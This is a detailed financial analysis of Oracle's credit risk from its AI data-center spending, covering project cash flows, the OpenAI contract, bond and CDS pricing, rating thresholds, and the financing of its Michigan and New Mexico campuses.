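Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract for a new data center. Oracle leases the building and spends $10 billion on chips and other equipment. Once everything is running, the customer pays $4 billion a year, and rent, power and staff cost Oracle $1 billion a year. In the first year, only half the capacity is running on average, so the customer pays $2 billion. The table shows cash flow before interest and tax, first for this project alone and then for a company that starts an identical project every year.

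| Year | One project ($ billion) | Running total | A new project every year ($ billion) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | -10 | -10 | -10 | -10 |
| 1 | +1 | -9 | -9 | -19 |
| 2 | +3 | -6 | -6 | -25 |
| 3 | +3 | -3 | -3 | -28 |
| 4 | +3 | 0 | 0 | -28 |
| 5 | +3 | +3 | +3 | -25 |

The single project recovers its cost at the end of year 4 and earns its whole $3 billion surplus in year 5. Interest at 7% would use up about $2 billion of that surplus. A company that starts one such project every year has to raise $28 billion, and its free cash flow first turns positive in year 5, even if every project goes to plan. Oracle's position is harder because its spending has grown each year.

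According to *甲骨文电话会* (龙玥, 2026), Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts in September that a project turns almost all of its after-tax EBITDA into free cash flow soon after it ramps up. The example also does this from year 2, but only because Oracle has already bought the equipment.

### How quickly the backlog becomes revenue

Oracle's backlog of contracted revenue rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $638 billion in May 2026, and then by another $26 billion over the summer. Less than 14% of the May backlog is due within twelve months, unless Oracle beats its revenue forecast. The company expects at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027, which equals 14% of that backlog, and some of this revenue will come from new sales.

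Maxson expected about half of the August backlog, or $332 billion, to become revenue within 36 months. That averages about $111 billion a year, well above Oracle's total revenue today. The other half is due after August 2029. The AI contracts Oracle signed over the summer won't produce revenue until fiscal 2028 at the earliest, although Oracle says they won't add to its capital expenditure.

Signed contracts can also fall through. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal* that Oracle dropped a five-year, $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent after the US government intervened. That deal was only about 1% of the backlog, and the cause was political. Losing OpenAI would be a much bigger problem.

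### Spending first, free cash flow later

Oracle expects gross capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, or at most $70 billion after customer repayments. In *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts*, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) had predicted $67.5 billion. Within two months, Oracle's gross forecast was above their prediction, but its net forecast is close to it, so customers are paying for most of the increase over what they predicted.

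Oracle said at its October 28 investor day that capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then decline. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and expects to fund its own growth from fiscal 2029, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Analysts had generally expected free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029.

| Fiscal year | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
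|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $21.2 billion | -$0.4 billion |
| 2026 | $55.7 billion | -$23.7 billion |
| 2027 | $90 billion to $95 billion gross, at most $70 billion net (Oracle) | About -$42 billion (S&P, July) |
| 2028 | Still at its peak (Oracle) | About -$25 billion (S&P, July); positive in the second half (Oracle) |
| 2029 | Lower (Oracle) | At least $30 billion (Oracle) |

Oracle's cash deficit in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was $5.4 billion, smaller than S&P's forecast of a $42 billion deficit for the year would suggest, although customer prepayments helped reduce it. To reach S&P's figure, Oracle would have to run deficits averaging about $12 billion in each of the other three quarters. To stay within its own capital expenditure forecast for the year, it has to cut capital spending from $28.5 billion in the first quarter to about $21 billion or $22 billion a quarter.

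The fiscal 2029 target requires a much larger change. If S&P is right about fiscal 2028, free cash flow has to improve by $55 billion in one year. Fitch's forecasts imply EBITDA of $99 billion in fiscal 2029. After interest and taxes, which might total about $20 billion, roughly $80 billion would remain. Oracle could then spend about $50 billion on capital expenditure and still meet its target, but that would require cutting net spending by nearly a third from the fiscal 2027 limit.

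The new capacity also has to open on schedule. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of data centers over the next few years and to have more than 10 gigawatts in total by the end of fiscal 2028, in May 2028. It delivered 850 megawatts in the quarter to August, almost three times the previous quarter's total. To have all 7 gigawatts ready by May 2028, Oracle would need to deliver about 1 gigawatt every quarter from September 2026, more than in its best quarter so far.

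Oracle has kept the $225 billion revenue target for fiscal 2030 that it gave in October 2025, although its backlog grew by $209 billion in the year to August. The company may be cautious, or it may have assumed in 2025 that it would win contracts like these. Either way, the larger backlog has made the target more secure.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). That is about 45% of Oracle's August backlog, and S&P put OpenAI's share of the May backlog at roughly half. Spread evenly, the contract costs $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November.

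Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was about 20% below its plan. OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Two flat months are weak evidence about a five-year contract, especially since OpenAI's revenue had grown by almost 50% in the third quarter. But even a pause matters, because OpenAI needs fast growth to afford its commitments.

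OpenAI is also spending more than it planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that its cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, is expected to be about 80% above the earlier forecast for 2026, with another $40 billion in 2027. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter.

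At the end of October, OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion. It now plans to list its shares in 2027, possibly in the first half.

OpenAI is not about to run out of money, however. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, OpenAI would still have about $90 billion at the end of 2027 without raising more. Even if revenue fell $25 billion short of the 2027 forecast and OpenAI did not cut spending, about $65 billion would remain.

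OpenAI could also sell shares at a lower price. It is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), so a $20 billion round would give investors less than 2% of the company. At half that valuation, they would get just over 3%. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price in early December, so public investors have not turned against AI developers in general.

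OpenAI has computing commitments of about $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Paying that evenly from 2027 would cost almost $190 billion a year, which is incompatible with a forecast cash burn of $40 billion in 2027 unless revenue more than doubles immediately. Most of the payments must therefore fall in 2028 or later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in July to expect total cash burn of $278 billion. That is lower than its previous projection but still more than twice the cash it has now.

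### Whether OpenAI can leave or change the contract

Neither Oracle nor OpenAI has published the terms on which OpenAI could end their contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and finds no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of them, including Oracle's. OpenAI can partly cancel the other $42 billion, which is with two smaller suppliers.

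Anthropic had to disclose more when it listed its shares. It cannot cancel about $442 billion of its contracts in ordinary circumstances, and some of them require it to pay whether or not it uses the computing power. But it can end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. If OpenAI's contract with Oracle has a similar clause, late delivery could give OpenAI grounds to leave. OpenAI's own listing documents may show in 2027 whether the contract has one.

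Under accounting rules, a company can generally count revenue as contracted only for the period in which the customer is bound, so OpenAI presumably can't cancel most of the $300 billion commitment without a substantial penalty. But the two companies could still renegotiate. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle would probably prefer lower or later payments to suing a customer that couldn't pay.

OpenAI has a strong reason to keep paying for the capacity it already uses. It trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, where six of the eight buildings were in use by September. If OpenAI had to cut back, it would probably start with sites that have not opened. That would hurt Oracle less if Oracle had not yet bought the chips for them, but Oracle could still owe rent on the buildings.

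### Finding another tenant

Oracle's best answer to doubts about OpenAI is that other customers would want the computing power. Customer demand was growing faster than supply in September, according to 智通财经's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026). Oracle told analysts that customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. It had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in the quarter at prices 20% higher, and most of the chips under those contracts were at least four years old.

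The renewal price matters because the example project above had earned almost nothing after interest by the end of year 5. If the old chips then rented for 20% more than the original price, Oracle would collect $4.8 billion a year and keep $3.8 billion after costs, with no new equipment to buy. At half the original price, it would keep $1 billion a year. At a quarter, it would only cover its costs, and below that it would lose money each year until the lease ended.

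Oracle's recent renewals are encouraging, but they probably involved few chips, because its infrastructure business was much smaller four years ago. The renewals also took place during a shortage. In December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Oracle put more than 300,000 GPUs into service in one quarter. When the contracts for those GPUs expire around 2031, many competitors will have chips of the same age to rent out.

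Oracle's leases will also outlast its customer contracts by at least ten years. Oracle warns in its annual report that some customers may be heavily indebted and that it might be unable to rent unused space to others on acceptable terms.

Oracle also has few possible replacements for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts that AIStockWire counts. Microsoft is third with $71 billion and Meta fourth with $65 billion, so either company's total would replace little more than one year of OpenAI's payments to Oracle.

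If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle's chances of finding other tenants would depend largely on the reason. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power and might take over some of Oracle's data centers. Oracle could then probably find tenants, at least at a discount. If customers were spending less on AI in general, Anthropic would have spare capacity too, which would be a greater risk for Oracle's creditors.

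### If OpenAI paid half of what it owed

The calculation below is for fiscal 2029, when Oracle is supposed to pay for its own growth. It assumes that:

- OpenAI owes $60 billion that year, a fifth of its contract, and pays $30 billion.
- Oracle would otherwise have had free cash flow of $30 billion, EBITDA of $99 billion and net debt of three times EBITDA, or $297 billion.
- Oracle's costs don't change, so each missing dollar lowers both EBITDA and free cash flow by a dollar and leaves net debt a dollar higher.

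| What happens | Missing cash ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays in full | 0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI pays half; Oracle rents out all the unused capacity at 30% less | 9 | 21 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI pays half; Oracle rents out half the unused capacity at full price | 15 | 15 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI pays half; the unused capacity stays empty | 30 | 0 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI pays nothing; all its capacity stays empty | 60 | -30 | 9.2 |

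If OpenAI paid only half of what it owed and Oracle found no other tenant, Oracle would lose its entire free cash flow for the year. Its leverage would rise from 3 to 4.7 times EBITDA, mostly because EBITDA would fall. Oracle would spend less on power and taxes, so the lost cash might be closer to $25 billion. It could also delay buying chips, which would help its free cash flow but not its EBITDA.

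Oracle would need to start with leverage of about 2.8 or less to stay below S&P's limit of 4.5 after losing $30 billion. If it started at its self-imposed ceiling of 3.5, it would end up at about 5.5. S&P might excuse one bad year if OpenAI were likely to resume full payments, but a second would be hard to describe as temporary.

The table suggests that the outcomes between OpenAI paying in full and not paying at all matter just as much for the rating as those two extremes, though Chalfin and Pugh call the risk "binary". Oracle could probably stay investment grade if OpenAI paid half and other customers took the unused space, even at a sizable discount, but probably not if the space stayed empty for long.

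A smaller shortfall in fiscal 2028 would do more damage. On S&P's forecasts, Oracle would have revenue of roughly $119 billion that year, or EBITDA of about $53 billion at its fiscal 2026 margin. If OpenAI owed $30 billion and paid half, leverage would rise from S&P's forecast of 4.4 times EBITDA to about 6.5 times. OpenAI should still have enough cash to pay in full that year, but even a small shortfall could put Oracle's rating at risk.

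## What a lower rating does to Oracle's borrowing costs

The bonds Oracle sold in November 2026 cost it an average of about 7.8% a year, compared with roughly 5.4% for similar maturities in February. About two-thirds of the increase came from a wider spread, the extra yield investors demand over US Treasuries. S&P's July downgrade probably explains only a small part of the widening. Oracle's debt traded like junk before the cut, and its price fell furthest in months when no agency changed its rating. A fall to junk would hurt Oracle more by shrinking the group of investors who can lend to it than by raising its interest bill.

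### The February and November bond sales

On February 2 Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in eight parts, due in three to 40 years. Orders peaked at a record of around $129 billion, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026), or $126 billion, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). Investors often ask for more bonds than they want when they expect a sale to be popular, so these totals overstate the money on offer. But demand was strong enough for Oracle to reduce the spread on the 40-year bonds to 1.95 percentage points, from the 2.25 or so its bankers first suggested.

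A company selling new bonds usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. But Informa Connect, a financial information company, compared each part of Oracle's sale with Oracle's older bonds and found that the new ones paid the same yield or up to 0.03 percentage points less.

Oracle improved its terms by announcing, the day before the bond sale, that shareholders would supply half the money and that it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026. Some investors had expected it to borrow $40 billion to $60 billion. Its existing ten-year bonds had been trading about 1.75 percentage points above Treasuries, and it sold the new ones at 1.45 points above. On $25 billion of bonds, a difference of 0.3 points saves $75 million a year.

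The November sale was smaller and much more expensive. Oracle was one of 17 investment-grade borrowers that came to market that Monday, the most in one day since September, according to 中金在线's *甲骨文领衔17家美企单日密集发债 华尔街拉响信贷海啸警报* (2026). It offered the bonds in six parts, the shortest due in two years, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026), but sold only five, the first due in 2029. The coupons average 7.77%, so Oracle pays about $777 million a year in interest on the $10 billion.

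The table matches the November bonds with the February ones. The November spreads are estimates based on the assumption that Treasury yields rose evenly with maturity, from 4.75% at two years to 5.05% at 20 years, close to their levels in late October.

| Maturity | February spread (points) | November amount | November coupon | Estimated November spread (points) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
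| 3 years | 0.95 | $2.0 billion | 7.000% | 2.25 | 1.30 |
| 5 years | 1.15 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% | 2.65 | 1.50 |
| 7 years | 1.30 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| About 10 years | 1.45 | $2.5 billion | 8.000% | 3.10 | 1.65 |
| 20 years | 1.70 | $1.5 billion | 8.650% | 3.60 | 1.90 |

The estimate for the 20-year bonds matches the spread of about 3.6 points that Oracle's bankers first suggested, according to 金融界. If the bankers then reduced the spread, as they did in February, Treasury yields must have been a little higher than assumed, and Oracle's spread must have risen a little less.

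Oracle sold 30-year and 40-year bonds in February, but none longer than 20 years in November. It may not have wanted to lock in such high rates for decades, or investors may have been unwilling to lend for that long. Oracle will have to repay or refinance $3.75 billion of the November debt by the end of 2031, so its rating over that period will affect the final cost of that borrowing.

### Where the extra cost came from

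Treasury yields in early February were roughly 3.7% at three years and 4.9% at 20 years. At those yields plus Oracle's February spreads, the mix of maturities it sold in November would have cost about 5.4%. Oracle actually paid about 2.4 points more. Higher Treasury yields account for roughly 0.8 points of the difference and Oracle's wider spread for 1.6. On $10 billion of debt, those come to about $80 million and $160 million a year.

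Some of the 1.6-point increase could reflect wider spreads for all companies. According to TwentyFour Asset Management, the average spread on BBB corporate bonds was about 0.95 points in February, so Oracle was already paying about half a point more than average at ten years. But DoubleLine noted that the broader market was still calm in September. Even if the BBB average had risen by 0.3 points by November, about 1.3 points of the increase would be specific to Oracle or to AI borrowers.

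Most of those 1.3 points are probably specific to Oracle. 金融界 reports that investors were demanding more from companies tied to the AI boom, but in early August insurance against an Oracle default already cost more than twice as much as insurance against a default by its peers. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, gave Ranganathan one reason for bond investors to charge a company like Oracle more. If founder Larry Ellison's bet on AI succeeds, shareholders will get most of the gains, but bondholders will share the losses if it fails.

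### The price of default insurance

A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays an annual premium and receives compensation if the company defaults. At a price of 385 basis points, or 3.85%, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $385,000 a year.

Investors were watching this price well before Oracle's February plan. Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, checked it every morning in October 2025, according to *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026). She expected it to be an early sign of nervousness about AI spending. On February 2, a measure of Oracle's credit risk improved by the most in almost five years, but the improvement did not last.

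| Date | Five-year CDS price (basis points) | Rating actions since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | About 160 to 170 | |
| By early August 2026 | 215 | All three agencies affirmed in February; S&P cut to BBB- in July |
| Early October 2026 | About 320 | None |
| November 25, 2026 | 356 | Moody's and Fitch affirmed |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 | None |

The first figure is inferred from a 金融界 report that the October price was almost double its level at the start of the year. Ranganathan reported that the August figure was an 18-year high, when peers' CDS traded at around 80. 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) reported a new high in late November. By then, according to Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (2026), traders were pricing Oracle's and SpaceX's debt like junk. The December figure comes from the data provider Markit,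 via 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

Traders often convert a CDS price into a probability of default by assuming that creditors would recover 40% of their money. On that assumption, Oracle's 385 basis points implies a 6.4% chance of default each year, or about 27% over five years. Its peers' 80 basis points implies about 6% over five years. Both probabilities are too high as forecasts, because CDS sellers also charge for taking the risk, but the gap between Oracle and its peers is still large.

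The price of Oracle's CDS could also overstate the danger to Oracle because investors use the CDS to bet on other AI companies. TwentyFour Asset Management predicted in February that people would use Oracle's CDS and shares to bet on OpenAI, whose shares were not listed. A fund that had lent to several AI companies might also buy protection on Oracle as a hedge for all of them.

Bond investors were demanding a spread almost as high as the price of Oracle's CDS. The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47% on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. If Treasury yields at that maturity were still about 4.8%, the spread over Treasuries was about 3.7 percentage points. If these were the 7.45% bonds Oracle had sold a month earlier, the buyers had lost about 4% of what they paid, more than six months' interest.

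### Whether the ratings moved the price

Oracle's borrowing costs rose long before S&P downgraded it. In September 2025, 40-year Oracle bonds sold at a spread of 1.37 points, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). In February 2026, the same maturity sold at 1.95 points. Between the two sales, the spread on the September bonds widened by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and for some weeks Oracle's debt was "trading like junk", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). No agency cut Oracle's rating in those months, though Moody's and S&P had given it negative outlooks in July 2025.

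Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded roughly 5.7% in February. After S&P cut Oracle's rating in July, Stanciuc reported a yield of about 6.5%, already closer to the BB range than to the BBB average. By November Oracle was paying 8%. The yield rose about 0.8 points between February and the downgrade, then another 1.5 points with no further change in any of the three ratings. CDS prices also hit records in October, November and December without a new downgrade.

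The rating could still have had some effect. Investors who expected a downgrade may have sold before it happened, so the rating may explain part of the earlier price fall. Oracle's bonds also kept weakening after S&P acted. By early August, less than four weeks later, Ranganathan reported yields of 7% to 8%. The cut may have led investors to demand higher yields by making a later fall to junk look more likely. But the June spending forecast and the $260 billion of leases would have worried investors whatever S&P did.

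News about how much Oracle planned to borrow had clearer effects. Spreads on its existing bonds fell by about 0.3 percentage points after the February announcement. They fell again on June 11, even as Oracle's shares tumbled, after the company repeated that it expected to sell no more bonds that calendar year. *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook* (Mutua, 2026) reported that the spread on a bond due in 2041 narrowed by 0.15 points, to 2 points.

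TwentyFour Asset Management concluded in February that Oracle's bonds had been weak mainly because investors feared a flood of new ones, and much less because they doubted Oracle's business. The rallies fit that explanation, and Oracle's unexpected bond sale in November probably revived the fear. But fear of new supply can't explain why Oracle's CDS price kept rising after November 20, when the company declared itself fully funded, having sold everything its October funding cap allowed. The price jumped 21 basis points on December 4 after the reports of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. By then investors were evidently worried about whether Oracle's largest customer could pay.

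Forecasts based on the supply explanation did badly. In February, Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid of Bloomberg Intelligence said the spread on Oracle's 40-year bonds could narrow over time from its initial 2.25 percentage points to about 1.75. In June the spread on a slightly shorter bond, due in 2052, was still 2.09 points, and by November the spread on even Oracle's 20-year debt was about 3.6 points.

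### How Oracle would leave the investment-grade indexes

A bond index is a list of bonds that funds use as a benchmark or copy directly. In February, Oracle had $95 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index, the most of any company outside the financial sector. In July it had $117 billion, second to Amazon.

Bloomberg uses the middle of a bond's three ratings to decide whether it belongs in its investment-grade indexes. Oracle's middle rating is BBB, and it would stay BBB if S&P alone cut Oracle to junk.

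| S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Middle rating | In the index? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB- | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | Yes (now) |
| BB+ | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | Yes |
| BBB- | Baa3 | BBB | BBB- | Yes |
| BB+ | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | Yes |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB | BB+ | No |

Two agencies therefore have to rate Oracle junk before it leaves the index. That would take at least three notches of downgrades in total, one from S&P and two from either Moody's or Fitch. An index that averages the three ratings could keep Oracle slightly longer, depending on the third agency's rating.

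Morgan Stanley's Lindsay Tyler warned that Oracle could receive a second rating at the lowest investment grade. That would not remove Oracle from any major index, but it would leave little room for further downgrades. If S&P and Moody's both rated Oracle at that level, a one-notch downgrade from each would make it a fallen angel. Tyler, whom Ranganathan quotes, did not think this was imminent. She called it a medium-term risk that depended on whether Oracle could finish its projects and earn money from them.

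But agencies can move quickly. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, all three would see the same bad news, and one of them could cut Oracle's rating by two notches at once, as Moody's did in 2020.

### Forced selling and the size of the junk market

A fund that tracks an investment-grade index has to sell bonds that drop out of it, usually around the end of the month. Pension funds and other investors often have rules against buying or keeping junk bonds. Some of these rules use the middle rating, and stricter ones use the lowest, so a junk rating from S&P alone could force some sales even while Oracle stayed in the index. Insurers can generally keep the bonds but must hold more capital against them, which gives many a reason to sell.

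Investors who specialize in junk would have to buy most of what the others sold. The US investment-grade bond market is worth about $8 trillion, according to The Star, so Oracle's $117 billion of bonds made up about 1.5% of it. The US junk bond market is worth only about $1.5 trillion. Including the November sale, Oracle could add up to $127 billion, which would be about 8% of the enlarged market. Many junk bond funds follow indexes that limit any one company to 2%. When Ford was downgraded to junk in 2020, it added about $36 billion of bonds to the market.

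Research on earlier fallen angels disagrees about how much forced selling matters. Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad found in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011) that US insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell downgraded bonds. The bonds most exposed to such selling fell in price and later recovered. The recovery suggests that prices had fallen too far, because a lasting loss of creditworthiness would have kept them low. The effect was larger when insurers as a group were in trouble and other buyers were short of money.

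In *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure*, by contrast, Brent Ambrose, Kelly Cai and Jean Helwege found that insurers sold only a small part of their holdings after a downgrade to junk. After accounting for the bad news that often accompanies a downgrade, they found little evidence that the selling itself pushed prices down.

Neither study covers anything as large as Oracle. Its size makes the first result more relevant, particularly if Oracle fell to junk because demand for AI had collapsed, since buyers of junk bonds might then also be losing money on other AI debt. But investors who worry about having to sell have been able to do so gradually since late 2025, and the current price already includes some of the damage. Index funds are an exception, because they can't sell early without deviating from the index they track.

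If forced selling raised Oracle's yields by one percentage point, its November bonds due in 2029 would lose almost 3% of their value and those due in 2046 about 9%. Investors who could wait would recover that loss if yields came back down. Oracle would lose nothing unless it had to borrow while yields were high, so when it refinances matters more to it than how far its bonds fall.

### Commercial paper and the bank credit line

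A downgrade can hurt Oracle's very short-term borrowing even if the company stays investment grade. Companies sell commercial paper mostly to money market funds, which generally buy only paper with the two highest short-term grades. S&P rates Oracle A-3, its third-highest. Moody's usually pairs a Baa2 rating with its second-highest short-term grade and Baa3 with its third. If Moody's cut Oracle one notch, from Baa2 to Baa3, the company would probably have two third-tier ratings and very few buyers for its commercial paper.

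This matters less to Oracle than to a company that borrows week by week to pay its bills, because the November sale left Oracle with plenty of cash. But Oracle will need short-term credit more as it spends that money.

Oracle also has a $10 billion revolving credit line, a bank loan that it can draw and repay as needed. Ranganathan reports that the interest rate on this line depends explicitly on Oracle's rating. If a downgrade added a quarter of a percentage point and Oracle had borrowed the full amount, it would pay an extra $25 million a year. The interest rate on some debt for data centers built for Oracle also depends on its rating.

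A lower rating would not raise the interest Oracle pays on most of its existing bonds. EconoTimes describes all five series sold in November as fixed-rate notes. Some companies agree to pay a higher coupon if they lose their investment-grade rating, but press accounts of Oracle's February and November sales mention no such promise. Without one, Oracle will pay 8.65% on its 2046 bonds whatever its rating. However, Oracle warned in its annual results, published shortly before S&P's cut, that a rating change could limit its access to short-term financing and raise the interest on its "outstanding or future debt", which fits the credit line.

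### What one percentage point would cost

Suppose a fall to junk added one percentage point to the cost of everything Oracle borrows from then on. This is a fairly severe assumption because Oracle already pays a rate typical of junk. Suppose also that Oracle fully draws its credit line and borrows the $16 billion that S&P's July forecasts imply it would be short by the end of fiscal 2028. About $10 billion of its debt comes due in fiscal 2028, and the table uses that amount for each of three years.

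| Borrowing | Amount | Extra interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing debt due over three years | $30 billion | $300 million |
| Covering the cash shortfall | $16 billion | $160 million |
| Drawing the whole credit line | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Total | $56 billion | $560 million |

An extra $560 million a year is less than 2% of Oracle's fiscal 2026 EBITDA and about a tenth of what it pays in common dividends. The cost would build up gradually as old bonds came due. Another percentage point of interest on all of Oracle's roughly $135 billion of bonds and loans would cost $1.35 billion a year, but it would take decades to reach that amount because some of the bonds don't mature until 2066.

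Refinancing will be expensive even if Oracle keeps all three ratings. If it repaid $10 billion of old bonds with a 3% coupon by selling new ones at the November average of 7.77%, its annual interest would rise from $300 million to $777 million. If it were rated junk and paid one percentage point more, it would owe $877 million a year. The downgrade would account for $100 million of that $577 million increase, and the rest would come from higher Treasury yields and investors' existing doubts about Oracle.

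The extra interest would also barely change Oracle's leverage. Even if Oracle borrowed to pay the full $560 million a year for three years, its debt would grow by about $1.7 billion, or less than 0.1 times fiscal 2026 EBITDA.

All of this assumes that Oracle could still find enough lenders. Replacing $10 billion a year in the junk market looks possible in normal conditions, though Oracle would be one of the largest borrowers there. But raising $25 billion in one day, as it did in February, would require the junk market to absorb new debt equal to almost 2% of its size. If Oracle couldn't borrow at a reasonable rate, it would have to get the money from shareholders, customers and suppliers, or build less.

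## What a fall to junk would do to data center construction

Oracle leases many of its new data centers from developers, who build them largely with borrowed money. The developers' lenders count on Oracle's rent for repayment, so a fall to junk would also affect debt that Oracle didn't issue. Campuses that already have financing would probably go ahead, but developers still looking for lenders could open theirs late or fail to get financing.

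### The Michigan campus

Related Digital, a developer, and funds run by the investment firm Blackstone are building a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where Oracle plans to provide computing power to OpenAI. Blackstone's *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026) announced the funding on April 24. About $2 billion is equity. The other $14 billion comes from notes that pay 7.5% and are due in 2045, according to the law firm Paul Hastings (2026).

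The company that issued the notes exists only to own this campus. KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency, rated the notes BBB on May 1, the same rating Oracle then had from all three large agencies. The campus will have 974 megawatts of capacity in four buildings. An Oracle subsidiary has leased each building, and Oracle Corporation guarantees all four leases.

The lease terms protect the lenders well. Oracle pays all the running costs and maintains the buildings, including their structure. It has few rights to end the leases or reduce the rent, and it can't leave over construction delays. Rent starts on a fixed date, well after the builders expect to finish. KBRA expects the buildings to be substantially complete between December 2026 and January 2028.

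KBRA expects the campus to earn an average of 1.14 times what it owes on the notes each year. If the owners repay the notes in equal annual installments over 17 years, they would owe about $1.5 billion a year and need about $1.7 billion in rent to reach that ratio. A 12% shortfall in rent would use up the margin.

Only Oracle pays that rent, so the notes can hardly be much safer than Oracle. KBRA says it could downgrade them if Oracle's credit quality deteriorates. It doesn't say what Oracle rating would lead to a downgrade, but it would struggle to justify a BBB rating on the notes if the large agencies all rated Oracle junk. A bankrupt US company can reject even a lease with no exit clause, and the law generally limits the landlord's claim for future rent to three years' worth at most.

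A downgrade would hurt the noteholders more than the construction work, because the developers have already raised the $16 billion at a fixed rate. But Braddock (2026), in *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*, put the cost of the whole project at more than $43 billion. The remaining $27 billion or more is probably mostly for chips and other equipment, which Oracle or its customers have to pay for before the building can earn Oracle anything.

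The developers also had trouble raising the $16 billion, even with Oracle two notches above junk. According to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, the investment firm Blue Owl considered joining but backed out, and Blackstone put in half of what it had first considered. A planned construction loan became a bond. Lenders also insisted on changing Oracle's lease so that Oracle would have to pay even for capacity it didn't use.

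The asset manager Pimco then bought most of the notes, about $10 billion, according to The Star's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (2026). Pimco had sold about half by late October and had stayed out of the loan for Oracle's New Mexico campus, according to 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. The notes' price had fallen from 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88. At that price they yield roughly 9%, so the next developer with an Oracle lease would probably have to pay more than 7.5% and might have to find a different main buyer.

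### The Jupiter loan

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and an important part of Oracle's contract with OpenAI. A group of banks lent $18 billion for it in late 2025, and Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in it.

Dubitsky wrote in November 2026 that the loan had recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. That price seems to date from September 18, when banks in the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, privately quoted 89 to 91 cents, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Quotes are weaker evidence of the loan's market price than completed sales. But the banks' attempt to sell the loan more widely had stalled, leaving them with more Oracle-related debt than they had planned to keep, according to a Financial Times report cited by 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*.

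Suppose a bank lends $1 billion, intending to keep $200 million and sell the rest. If it sells at 90 cents on the dollar, it loses $80 million, probably much more than its fee for arranging the loan. It can avoid realizing that loss by keeping the whole loan, but then it has less room to lend for the next Oracle campus. Oracle warns that lenders' limits on their exposure to one borrower could raise its costs or restrict its access to debt.

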